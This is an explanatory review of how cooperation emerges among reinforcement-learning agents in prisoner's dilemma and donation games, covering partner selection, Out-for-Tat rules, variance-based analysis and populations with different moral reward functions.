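# How cooperation and moral behaviour develop in mixed populations of learning agents

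## The games, the learners and the ways they can differ

In game theory, an agent cooperates when it gives up some of its own reward so that another agent benefits, and defects when it gives up nothing. Many groups would do well if everyone cooperated, but each member would do even better by defecting while the others cooperate. Barfuss, Flack and colleagues call this a social dilemma in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025), and give fisheries, the atmosphere and public infrastructure as examples. Biologists, physicists and computer scientists study these dilemmas by simulation. They define a small game, create a population of agents that change their behaviour in response to rewards, let them play for thousands of rounds, and record how much cooperation remains. Many of the classic models used identical agents, but more recently researchers have given agents different rewards, learning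 speeds or strategies to see whether the mix changes the outcome.

In the 1970s John Maynard Smith and George Price founded evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when successful ones leave more copies. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a very short program called tit-for-tat won. Researchers later brought learning agents to the repeated game, at first to find good play against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, according to *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Sandholm and Crites (1996) worked on this game in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, when most research on learning from reward still dealt with a single agent.

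### The dilemma in numbers

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, use these payoffs:

| A player's own move | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
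| Defect | 4 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p on average, and defecting earns 4p + 1(1 − p) = 3p + 1. At p = 0.9, for example, the averages are 2.7 and 3.7. Defecting always earns exactly 1 more, so it is the better choice in a single round whatever a player believes about the other. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. It gives each player 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

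Much of the literature uses the donation game, the form in which *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* presents the problem. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b greater than c. Two cooperators get b − c each, two defectors get 0, and when only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −c and the defector b. Whatever the other player does, defecting yields exactly c more than cooperating. The payoffs in the table are equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, whose payoffs are 2, −1, 3 and 0. Adding 1 to each gives 3, 0, 4 and 1. Since adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change anyone's incentives, the ratio b/c, which measures the benefit of cooperation per unit of cost, is useful for comparing studies whose payoff tables look very different.

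When a game is repeated, a player can respond to earlier moves and so punish the other's defection in later rounds. But the folk theorem shows that, over a long enough horizon, a great many outcomes can be Nash equilibria, from permanent defection to permanent cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that we cannot tell from equilibrium analysis alone which of these outcomes a population will reach. That depends on how the agents learn and whom they meet, which is why researchers simulate them.

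### Reciprocity, direct and indirect

Under direct reciprocity, an agent decides whether to help another based on how that agent has treated it. The simplest such strategies depend only on the other player's last move, so two probabilities describe each one: the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Always-defect is (0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which repeats the other player's last move, is (1, 0). Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes cooperates after defection, so its second probability is between 0 and 1.

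The generosity matters because agents make mistakes. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first answers that retaliation, and the two take turns defecting until another accident stops them. With the payoffs above, each alternately earns 4 and 0, an average of 2 instead of 3. If both forgive a defection one time in three, an accident sets off only two retaliations on average before cooperation resumes. *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* notes the same advantage. It also notes that direct reciprocity in general requires each agent to remember its last dealings with every other, which becomes hard in a large population.

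Indirect reciprocity does not require the same two agents to meet more than once, as *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* stresses. An agent decides whether to help another based on that agent's reputation, which records how it treated third parties, so a cooperator can expect help from strangers in return. This requires a way to observe acts and an assessment norm, a rule that determines which acts earn a good or bad reputation.

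### How the agents learn

Q-learning is the most common learning rule in these simulations. In its basic form the agent keeps a table with a row for each situation it can tell apart, called a state, and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) is an estimate of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After every round the agent revises the one entry it has just used. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

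Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state that follows, and the last term uses the highest entry in the row for s′. The learning rate α sets how much of the old estimate the agent replaces at each update. The discount factor γ sets how much weight the agent gives to future payoffs. At γ = 0 it considers only the present payoff, and near 1 it values future payoffs almost as much as present ones.

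For example, an agent might use the other player's last move as its state, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The other player has just cooperated, and the agent's estimate for cooperating in that state is 20. Both players now cooperate, so the agent collects 3 and returns to the same state, where its highest estimate is 22. The new estimate for cooperating is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (3 + 0.9 × 22) = 18 + 2.28 = 20.28. If the other player had defected instead, the reward would have been 0 and the next state "the other defected". With a highest estimate of 10 in that state, the estimate for cooperating would have fallen to 18.9. The agent does not use the other player's aims in either calculation.

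The agent usually takes the action with the highest table entry, but with a small probability ε it picks at random so that it keeps learning the value of the other actions. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate these values instead, as in the work of Tennant and colleagues.

The information a designer includes in an agent's state limits what the agent can learn. Early studies often gave each agent only its own previous move, which Zheng and colleagues consider too little information. Such an agent cannot learn tit-for-tat because it has no record of what the other player did.

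A policy-gradient learner directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) represent an agent in the repeated dilemma with five numbers: its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agent plays a batch of games, checks which choices brought more reward than usual, and makes those choices a little more likely. The learning rate sets the size of this change. In a game this simple, researchers can also calculate the direction of steepest improvement exactly instead of estimating it from sampled games. A Q-learner's preferred action switches when its estimate for another action becomes higher, whereas a policy-gradient learner changes gradually, for example from a 60% chance of cooperating to 58%.

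Evolutionary game theory has mostly used imitation instead. An agent compares its payoff with a neighbour's and copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability that rises with the neighbour's advantage (one common version is the Fermi rule). Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounts for only about 62% of people's strategic choices. They also object that people usually see what others do, but much less often what others earn. Barfuss and colleagues identify a further problem for mixed populations, which is that imitation assumes all agents share one measure of success. An agent rewarded for equal outcomes has no reason to copy a neighbour who got rich by cheating.

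The choice of learning rule can change the result. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning*, placed 10,000 agents on a grid, where each played a five-person game with its four neighbours. Contributors paid 1 into a pool, which was multiplied by a factor r and shared equally among all five players. Cooperation appeared once r passed about 4.59 under imitation, but only about 3.29 under Q-learning. Cooperators formed clusters under imitation and were spread evenly under Q-learning. The learning rule was not the only difference, because the Q-learners also saw whether cooperators or defectors were in the majority around them. The comparison also holds only for patient agents with a low learning rate; impatient or forgetful Q-learners failed to cooperate. Still, a result about imitators cannot be assumed to hold for individual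 learners.

The two traditions are closer in their mathematics. The replicator equation describes how the shares of strategies change in an evolving population. Barfuss and colleagues point out that it also describes an idealised individual learner, if the population's shares are replaced by the agent's probabilities of choosing each action.

### Why learners so often end in mutual defection

A single learner in a stable environment can learn slowly because what it has already learned remains true. In a population of learners, each agent's environment consists largely of other agents that are also changing. An estimate that an agent formed while its opponent cooperated becomes outdated once the opponent learns to defect. Foerster and colleagues attribute part of this problem to ordinary learners treating the other agent as a static part of the environment.

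Learners usually drift towards defection. Agents that start with random strategies mostly do not reciprocate, because their next move depends little on what their opponent did. Against such an opponent, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff and brings hardly any benefit in return, just as in the single round, so each learner shifts towards defection. Once both have shifted, neither has a reason to go back to cooperating, because the best reply to a determined defector is to defect.

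Wolfe and Plotkin give the exact condition for strategies that depend only on the other player's previous move. Cooperating more raises a player's payoff only if the opponent's probability of cooperating is higher after cooperation than after defection by more than c/b. When b is twice c, the difference must exceed one half. If a simulation draws both of an opponent's probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, only one opponent in eight meets that condition.

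Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of ordinary gradient learners on payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 2, shifted so that mutual cooperation gives −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs the learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection. Sampled policy gradients gave the same average as exact ones, so noise in the gradient estimates did not cause the defection.

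There are exceptions, however. Zheng and colleagues review work in which two Q-learners reach a high level of cooperation when both learn slowly and value the future highly. That work used a b/c ratio of 6, which favours cooperation, so its result is not directly comparable with the figure of −1.98. The agents sustained cooperation through win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. If one of two players using this strategy defects by accident, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

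Some economists suspect that cooperation among Q-learners is an artefact of how experimenters train them. In many studies the agents explore less and less until they stop, so they may get stuck in a cooperative pattern. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, tested this by letting two Q-learners with a memory of one round explore forever. These agents keep moving among 256 possible pairs of strategies, so the natural measure of cooperation is the share of time they spend in cooperative pairs. For some payoffs and learning settings, they spend more time in these pairs than in mutual defection.

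Meylahn and Schäfer offer stability as the explanation. A strategy pair survives random exploration better when the agents' estimates for the best and second-best actions are far apart, because chance then rarely reverses their order. A boundary they derived from this idea separated cooperative from uncooperative settings with scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. This result greatly weakens the freezing objection, at least for two players, but it provides little evidence about a population of many different agents.

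### How members of a population can differ

Researchers call a population heterogeneous for several quite different reasons, and a result about one sort of difference need not hold for another.

Agents may differ in reward. One might learn from its own game payoff and another from the sum of both players' payoffs, so the same round can count as a success for one and a failure for the other. Designers create this difference with an intrinsic reward, which they add to the game payoff or use in its place. Agents may also have the same reward and differ only in learning rate. After the same experience, one changes its behaviour much more than the other, so for a while they act differently. A more fundamental difference is the learning rule. A population might contain Q-learners, policy-gradient learners and imitators, which update their behaviour differently after the same events and may need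 different information to do so.

Some populations also include fixed agents, which follow one strategy and never learn, so the learners around them have something stable to adapt to. A fixed tit-for-tat player will keep rewarding cooperation however badly the others behave, while a learner that starts with tit-for-tat may abandon it. In the newest simulations, the agents run on different language models, the systems behind chatbots. Differences between these agents are the hardest kind to interpret because two models from different companies differ in training data, size and fine-tuning all at once, and the experimenter chose none of these differences for the experiment.

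Agents that start out identical also become different, because each explores at random and meets different partners. Barfuss and colleagues report that this randomness in learning can itself help cooperation, so studies of mixed populations should include a uniform population with the same amount of noise for comparison.

### "Moral", "convention" and "norm"

In this literature, "moral" describes either a pattern of behaviour, such as steady cooperation with partners who cooperate, or a reward function. Tennant and colleagues use the second sense and call an agent moral if its reward is anything other than its own game payoff. This includes agents most people would call immoral, such as one that earns a bonus for every defection. The opposite "kind" agent receives 5 points whenever it picks the action labelled cooperate. These labels don't imply that an agent understands kindness or cruelty,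 or has any view on right and wrong.

A convention is a shared way of behaving that each agent keeps to because the others do. Suppose two agents each earn 1 point if they use the same name for an object and nothing if they do not. If 90% of the population says A, saying A earns 0.9 on average and saying B earns 0.1. Nobody has to enforce A, because an agent that switches to B immediately lowers its own average score. B would have worked equally well if the population had started differently. Barfuss and colleagues therefore see conventions as a kind of collective memory, in which the group's history determines which of several stable outcomes it reaches.

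Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma cannot last on those terms, because a lone defector among cooperators gains 1 point in any single round. A norm in the stronger sense removes that advantage through approval or punishment. If the others fine each defection 2 points, defecting earns 3p − 1 and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting no longer pays more, though someone has to make the effort to impose the fines. Researchers who study indirect reciprocity use "norm" more technically. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, a social norm consists of an action rule, which specifies whom to help, and an assessment rule, which specifies how each act changes a reputation. The penalty for a bad reputation is then that other agents withhold help.

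## Selfish learners that can choose their partners

Identical selfish learners that meet at random usually end up defecting. A designer can change this by letting the agents choose their partners, without altering anyone's reward. A defector still gains in the current round, but it may lose good partners in the next.

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, gave this choice to 20 selfish Q-learners, each of which learned only from its own payoffs. They played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1. In every round, each agent saw the last move of every other agent, whoever that move was against, and picked one of them as a partner. The chosen agent could not refuse, and many agents could pick the same one. The agent then decided whether to cooperate, knowing only its partner's last move. Each agent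 had two small neural networks, one that learned whom to pick and one that learned how to play. Picking a partner earned no reward in itself. Tennant and colleagues later gave a similar choice to agents with moral rewards.

Under these rules, an agent can earn more by cooperating because others then pick it for more games. If everyone cooperates and the picks fall evenly, an agent plays two games per round on average, one that it starts and one that another agent starts, and earns 6. A known defector that nobody picks plays only the game it starts itself, and earns 4 if its partner cooperates anyway or 1 if the partner retaliates. Because behaviour affects how many games an agent plays, adding a constant to every payoff now changes how agents' totals compare. With payoffs of zero or more, an extra game never lowers an agent's total, even against a defector, and this favours agents that others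 often pick.

The population took about 15,000 training episodes to settle. At first the agents had not learned to tell good partners from bad, so defection had no consequences and nearly all of them learned to defect. From about episode 2,500 they became good at finding agents that had just cooperated, and defected against them. But cooperators now played more games than defectors, and some of those games were with each other. From about episode 5,000 exploitation fell steeply as more agents began to retaliate. By episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game. After episode 15,000 a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation. These results are averages over 14 runs. When Anastassacos and colleagues paired the agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect and continued to do so for the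 rest of training.

An agent that knows one past move of its partner has only four fixed strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the move, or do the opposite. Most agents ended up copying, which Anastassacos and colleagues call tit-for-tat. The copied move was often made against a third agent, so the strategy is closer to a very crude reputation system than to direct reciprocity. An agent's standing depends entirely on its latest move.

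An agent that punishes a defector does so by defecting, so in the next round it looks like a bad partner and fewer agents choose it. Agents that always cooperate avoid this loss of partners but still benefit when others punish defectors. Around episode 7,500, when inequality was highest, the always-cooperate agents earned more than the tit-for-tat agents, yet most of the population went on to adopt tit-for-tat. If too few agents did so, always-defect would become profitable again, so cooperation here depends on a strategy that does not earn the highest reward.

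The result also depends on how much the agents explore. In the main runs, they made a random move in the dilemma 5% of the time. More exploration moved the population through the early stages faster but left it less cooperative at the end. With too little exploration, the agents never reached cooperation, even in runs twice as long.

### How little choice is enough

In the earlier setup, agents could choose any partner, could not be refused, and knew everyone's last move. Leung and Turrini (2024), in *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, took away most of this freedom. Their 20 Q-learners start in random pairs and play 20 rounds per episode. Before each round, an agent can only stay with its current partner or leave. If either leaves, both go into a pool, from which the program draws new pairs at random, so an agent may get the same partner back.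 Each agent sees only the last move of its assigned partner. Everyone plays exactly one game per round, so popular agents no longer get extra games. The temptation to defect is also larger than before, because defecting against a cooperator yields 5 instead of 4.

Earlier researchers had found that cooperation can survive in games like this if agents must follow a rule called Out-for-Tat. Under this rule, an agent stays with a partner that has just cooperated and leaves one that has just defected. Leung and Turrini wanted to know whether agents would learn such a rule for themselves.

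The agents learned when to stay with a partner before they learned to cooperate. During the first 500 episodes they mostly defected and kept changing partners. By episode 3,000 many had learned to stay with a partner, either always or only if the partner cooperated, although most moves in the game were still defections. Mutual cooperation became more common than mutual defection at around episode 20,000. By episode 100,000 nearly 80% of agents cooperated, and in longer runs this levelled off at about 85%. Populations of 40 and 60 agents gave nearly the same results. When agents were matched randomly in every round, defection became dominant, as it usually does.

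Leung and Turrini explain the order by how easy each lesson is to learn. An agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whether it plans to cooperate or to exploit its partner, and it loses nothing by leaving a defector. Even a selfish defector therefore has reason to adopt Out-for-Tat. But once most agents use the rule, a defector can exploit each partner only briefly, while two cooperators that find each other can collect 3 points a round for the whole episode, or 60 in total. Out-for-Tat thus creates conditions that favour cooperation before many agents cooperate. When Leung and Turrini imposed the rule from the start, mutual defection declined sooner but the final level of cooperation was similar, at a little over 80%, so having to learn the rule seems to delay cooperation more than reduce it.

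Leung and Turrini did not test how robust this is to mistakes. Their agents explore less when one option looks clearly better, which helps good pairs last. They warn that agents with a constant rate of random moves, like those of Anastassacos and colleagues, might not do as well.

*Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, by Leung, Turrini and colleagues, limited the agents' information instead of their choice of partner. The payoffs were again 3, 0, 4 and 1, and each of 30 agents could again pick partners freely, but it remembered only the last move that another agent had made against it. Mutual cooperation stayed below 20%. It rose above 40% when both players, not just the one that picked, learned from each game about whom to pick. When a randomly chosen witness to each game also remembered what the two players did, more than 90% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation after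 about 17,000 episodes. In a population of 50 the figure fell to about 85%, and a second witness per game brought it back above 90%.

The witnesses help by making it less risky to try a new partner. Agents that relied only on their own experience picked an average of 1.5 different partners per episode, and had few alternatives when a trusted partner began to defect. With witnesses, the average was 4.26. So partner choice needs some information about agents one hasn't played with, but much less than the original experiment provided.

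Too much loyalty can also prevent full cooperation. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty*, Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini put 1,000 agents on a network, with an average of 30 neighbours each. The agents used Q-learning to decide which links to cut, but copied their move in the game from more successful neighbours. Out-for-Tat again became the dominant rule. Full cooperation appeared only when agents revised their links often enough relative to how often they copied a neighbour. When they revised links too slowly, some agents kept every link regardless of how the neighbour behaved, and defectors could keep exploiting them.

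### Why the partners have to differ

It is hard to tell from these simulations which ingredient is responsible for the results. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses a simpler model that allows an exact answer. Each agent has a single number, its probability of cooperating, and no memory, so it cannot play tit-for-tat. In each episode one agent plays a fixed number of rounds against partners from the population and then updates its probability by policy gradient. The modellers impose the rule for staying with a partner or leaving. The payoffs are those of the donation game with the cost of cooperating, c, added to each, which does not change the incentives because the number of rounds is fixed.

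In a two-round episode under Out-for-Tat, y is a partner's probability of cooperating, μ is the average of y in the population, and V is the variance of y, which measures how much the agents differ.

In the second round there is no future to consider, so cooperating simply costs c. In the first round it also costs c, but it affects who the next partner will be. If the agent defects, the pair splits up whatever the partner did, and the new partner cooperates with probability μ on average. If the agent cooperates, it keeps its partner with probability y and draws a new one with probability 1 − y. Averaged over all possible first partners, the next partner's probability of cooperating is then

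E[y · y + (1 − y) · μ] = E[y²] + μ − μ² = μ + V

because the variance is by definition E[y²] − μ². Cooperating in the first round therefore raises the next partner's expected cooperation by exactly V, which is worth bV to the agent. Adding up the effects of both decisions gives

advantage of cooperating = bV − 2c

When this is positive, policy gradient on average raises every agent's probability of cooperating, and when it is negative, policy gradient lowers it. An agent's own probability affects only how fast it changes.

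Variance matters because a good partner is worth keeping only if the agent might otherwise get a worse one. Suppose b = 10 and c = 1, so that V must exceed 0.2. If every agent cooperates half the time, V is 0, so a partner that has just cooperated is no better than a stranger. An agent that cooperates in both rounds then loses 2 points and gains nothing by it.

If half the agents cooperate with probability 0.1 and half with probability 0.9, a partner that has just cooperated is nine times as likely to come from the more cooperative half. It will therefore cooperate again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for a stranger. That is a gain of 0.32, but only half of all first partners cooperate, so the average gain is 0.16, which equals the variance of the cooperation probabilities. This gain is worth 1.6 points, less than the 2 points an agent loses by cooperating.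 With the two halves at 0.05 and 0.95, the variance is 0.2025 and the gain is worth 2.025 points, so an agent is slightly better off cooperating.

The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4, reaching that value only if half the population always cooperates and half always defects. In a two-round episode, cooperation can therefore increase on average only if b is more than 8 times c.

Longer episodes relax this condition, because only the last round has no later round in which cooperation can be rewarded. Russell and colleagues prove that if two rounds already favour cooperation, its advantage over H rounds is at least (H − 1)(bV − c) − c. The same steps give this lower bound for other populations too. With the halves at 0.1 and 0.9, three rounds are enough, since the bound is 2 × (1.6 − 1) − 1 = 0.2. For very long episodes, V only needs to be slightly above c/b. Wolfe and Plotkin's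 condition for reciprocating opponents has the same threshold, but here no individual opponent responds to anything. A learner that cooperates meets more cooperative partners on average, and this has the same effect on its payoff as reciprocity.

The formula does not explain all of the earlier results. Anastassacos and colleagues obtained cooperation with a b/c ratio of 3, at which the two-round advantage would be negative in any population. Their agents had longer episodes, could retaliate and could seek out cooperators instead of relying on chance to meet them. The theory covers only one of the forces that help cooperation in the simulations.

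### Other rules for staying and leaving

Out-for-Tat rewards cooperation with good partners. Russell and colleagues find exactly the same two-round advantage, bV − 2c, even under the opposite rule, reverse Out-for-Tat, where a pair stays together only if both defected.

The calculation mirrors the earlier one. An agent that cooperates always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. An agent that defects keeps its partner if the partner also defected, and such partners are less cooperative than average. Its next partner therefore cooperates with an average probability of only μ − V. In the population with halves at 0.1 and 0.9, a partner that has just defected will cooperate next time with probability 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a new partner. Keeping defectors together thus gives agents as strong an incentive to cooperate as keeping cooperators together.

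The symmetry holds for the incentive to cooperate when everyone is subject to the rule. The reverse rule is still unattractive to a selfish agent that can choose freely, because following it means leaving cooperators and staying with defectors. In Leung and Turrini's study, agents that could choose freely settled mostly on Out-for-Tat and on always staying.

"Always stay" and "always switch" both fail to sustain cooperation in the model of Russell and colleagues. Under either rule, an agent's move does not affect which partner it gets next, so each act of cooperation lowers its payoff by c and earns no later benefit. The population therefore converges to pure defection from any starting mix of strategies. For "always stay", this result depends on the agents having no memory. Leung and Turrini's agents could cooperate while always staying because a tit-for-tat player can punish a partner it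 never leaves.

### Where cooperation stops, and how it can start among identical agents

Even a population with enough variance does not become fully cooperative if each agent moves exactly as the average prediction says. As agents approach full cooperation they become more alike, so V falls, and the incentive to cooperate more falls with it. In the two-round game, the movement stops once V has dropped to 2c/b. This can happen early. In the example with b = 10 and c = 1, where the two halves of the population start at 0.05 and 0.95, the lower half rises to about 0.065 and the upper half to about 0.96 before the variance is back at 0.2. Average cooperation has then risen only from 50% to about 51%. A higher ratio of b to c lets cooperation rise further, but some agents must always remain less cooperative than others, because otherwise agents would have no reason to hold on to a cooperative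 partner.

In the simulations, agents with the same learning rule and no built-in differences come to cooperate, even though the formula predicts decline if V starts at 0. The results differ because the formula describes the average update, while real learners update on what happened to them. In this version of policy gradient, an agent becomes more likely to repeat the action it has just taken, in proportion to the reward that followed. Two agents that both cooperate half the time can therefore come to differ by chance. If one happens to cooperate in a high-reward episode and the other defects in one, the first becomes more cooperative and the second less.

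How far they drift depends on the learning rate α. The expected change over many episodes grows with α times the number of episodes, but the variance of the random changes grows with α² times that number. With ten times the learning rate and a tenth of the episodes, the expected change is the same but the random variance is ten times as large. Russell and colleagues tested this with 1,000 agents that started at exactly 0.5 under Out-for-Tat, running them ten times as long at a learning rate of 0.001 as at 0.01. Raising the learning rate was enough to produce a lasting cluster of cooperators, because the noise created the differences that partner selection depends on. All agents here share one learning rate, so the result doesn't cover populations in which some members permanently learn faster than others.

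Noise seems to matter even in the main simulations, which used b = 3 and c = 0.1. With these values, the variance V must exceed about 0.067, but the initial strategies had a variance of only 0.05. The average equation alone would predict less cooperation at first, yet a cooperating cluster formed under both Out-for-Tat and its reverse. A population can thus start with too little variance and reach the required level later.

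A version of the model that includes the noise matched these simulations closely over 5 million episodes. It predicts that agents eventually split into two groups, one that nearly always cooperates and one that nearly always defects. More than one such final state is possible, so the starting population and the learning rate influence how large each group becomes. Russell and colleagues prove that cooperation initially increases if the variance is high enough and the learning rate is low enough, but they do not prove that the increase lasts.

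A high learning rate does not always help either. When Leung and colleagues raised the learning rate in the experiment with witnesses, the Q-learners reached cooperation sooner, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80%. More agents had learned to cooperate unconditionally, which left the population less able to resist defectors.

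## Agents with different moral rewards

Partner choice sustains cooperation among selfish agents because each does better with a cooperative partner. An agent with a different reward may prefer another kind of partner, or may gain nothing from a cooperative one. Tennant and colleagues therefore studied partner choice in a single population where each agent learned from one of nine different rewards.

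Each population had 16 agents and ran for 30,000 episodes. In every episode each agent picked one partner and played a single prisoner's dilemma with it, so an episode contained 16 games. The payoffs were 3, 0, 4 and 1. The rules for choosing partners followed Anastassacos and colleagues. The agents were again Q-learners with one neural network for picking partners and one for playing, and both networks learned from the reward from the game. Agents picked partners at random 10% of the time and made random moves 5% of the time.

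Each of the nine populations had a different majority reward, shared by eight agents. The other eight agents each had a different one of the remaining rewards. Tennant and colleagues ran every population 20 times and averaged the results.

### The nine rewards

In the table below, m is the agent's own game payoff and o is its partner's. The last column gives the move that earns more reward in a single game, derived from the formulas and the payoffs.

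| Agent | Reward | Better move in a single game |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | m | Defect, by 1 |
| Utilitarian | m + o | Cooperate, by 2 |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 | Cooperate with a recent cooperator, by 5; otherwise no difference |
| Equality | 1 − \|m − o\| / (m + o) | The same move as the partner, by 1 |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Cooperate, by 5 |
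| Anti-utilitarian | −(m + o) | Defect, by 2 |
| Malicious deontological | 5 for defecting against a partner whose last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 | Defect against a recent cooperator, by 5; otherwise no difference |
| Inequality | \|m − o\| / (m + o) | The opposite move to the partner, by 1 |
| Aggression | 5 for defecting, otherwise 0 | Defect, by 5 |

Tennant and colleagues call the utilitarian, deontological, equality and kindness agents pro-social and their four opposites anti-social. All eight learn only from the intrinsic reward in the table, so a game payoff affects their learning only if it appears in their reward formula. A kind agent whose partners exploit it and leave it with a payoff of 0 in every game still receives its full intrinsic reward of 5 each time. This value is close to the largest game payoff, and smaller values did not change the overall results.

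Utilitarian and kind agents no longer face a dilemma. A utilitarian that cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 3, so the total rises by 2 whatever the partner does. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, but an equality agent earns the full equality reward of 1 in both cases. It therefore has no reason to prefer mutual cooperation, and gains only by matching its partner's move. An inequality agent gets the same reward for being exploited as for exploiting its partner.

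### How much of the cooperation comes from the mix

Cooperation was highest in the populations with a utilitarian or a kind majority, where it ended at around 70%. With a kind majority, it reached that level early, fell to about 60% around episode 9,000 and then recovered. With a utilitarian majority, it stayed near 60% for the first 10,000 episodes. Both populations were stable from about episode 13,000. With a deontological majority, cooperation dropped within the first 1,000 episodes and settled at 60%. It was lower than that with an equality or inequality majority, and lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

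These figures only partly support the idea that a cooperative majority makes a society cooperative, because much of the effect comes simply from the number of pro-social agents. A population with a pro-social majority has eight agents of the majority type and one of each of the other three pro-social types, so 11 of its 16 agents (69%) are pro-social. If all of them cooperated and everybody else defected, the cooperation rate would be 69% even if no agent had influenced another.

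A more careful count gives much the same answer. In the population with a utilitarian majority, ten agents (the eight utilitarians, the deontological agent and the kind one) learn to cooperate nearly always. Half of their random moves are defections, so they cooperate about 97.5% of the time and contribute 9.75 cooperative moves out of every 16, or 61%. The anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents contribute almost none. To bring the total to 70%, the remaining four agents (selfish, equality, inequality and malicious) would have to cooperate about 35% of the time on average, and all of them except the selfish one generally do not settle on pure defection. The population could therefore have reached 70% without the utilitarian majority changing any other agent's behaviour. This estimate counts every agent equally, although popular agents play more games.

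In the paper's appendix, Tennant and colleagues report a result that supports this reading: each type cooperates at a fairly consistent level across all nine populations, except for the equality and inequality agents. These are the two moral types whose better move depends on what the partner does, so one would expect their behaviour to vary with the population.

The population with a deontological majority also has ten reliable cooperators, so the same count predicts about 70% cooperation, but it reached only 60%. Tennant and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the deontological agents' choice of partners. They kept picking the anti-utilitarian and aggressive agents, which defected against them. If all eight deontological agents picked one of those two, the pair would make at least 10 of the 32 moves in an episode, compared with 4 if the picks were spread evenly. The deontological agents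 hardly ever defected themselves, but they lowered cooperation by giving defectors more games to play.

Running the same populations with random pairing would have separated these effects cleanly, but Tennant and colleagues did not do so.

### A selfish agent among equality-seekers

The one clear case of agents influencing others was a selfish agent among eight equality agents, which learned to cooperate nearly 40% of the time. Selfish agents defected most of the time in nearly every population, at a rate only slightly below the maximum that random exploration allows. When most of the population was utilitarian, the selfish agent cooperated more at first, but its cooperation rate fell to about 10% in the second half of training.

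The equality agents cooperated about 40% of the time, and Tennant and colleagues infer that this drove the selfish agent to a similar rate. That can't be the whole explanation, because a selfish agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that cooperates 40% of the time regardless of what anyone does. Defecting still earns it 1 point more in each game. The selfish agent also mostly defected against utilitarians, which cooperate far more often than equality agents.

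A more likely cause is that equality agents respond to their partner's last move. They are rewarded for making the same move as the partner, and the last move is all they have to predict the next one. If partners tend to repeat themselves, the best guess is to copy that move, which is a form of tit-for-tat. By Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, cooperating is the better choice with these payoffs if the partner's probability of cooperating after cooperation exceeds that after defection by more than 1/3. Equality agents may well meet this condition, whereas utilitarian and kind agents never do, because they cooperate with everybody. Tennant and colleagues did not measure how the equality agents' moves depended on their partners' past moves, so this explanation is a conjecture. That population also had only one selfish agent, so the 40% is an average over 20 agents from 20 separate runs. Some of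 them may have cooperated often and others hardly at all.

The equality majority did not achieve much equality. The average equality score per episode, where 1 means that both players in every game earned the same, never exceeded 0.7. Mutual defection contributed as much to this score as mutual cooperation.

### Why deontological agents picked defectors

Selfish agents look for cooperative partners. The deontological agents did the reverse, although their reward encodes a norm of treating cooperators well.

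These agents' reward is never positive, so the best they can do is avoid the penalty of 5, which they can do by cooperating with every partner who cooperated on their last move. The agents learned this very quickly and cooperated in almost 100% of their games. But they still moved at random in 5% of games, and half of those random moves were defections. An agent that has fully learned the norm therefore breaks it in 2.5% of its games with recent cooperators, and loses an average of 0.025 × 5 = 0.125 points per game with them. It loses nothing in games with recent defectors, because the norm permits either move.

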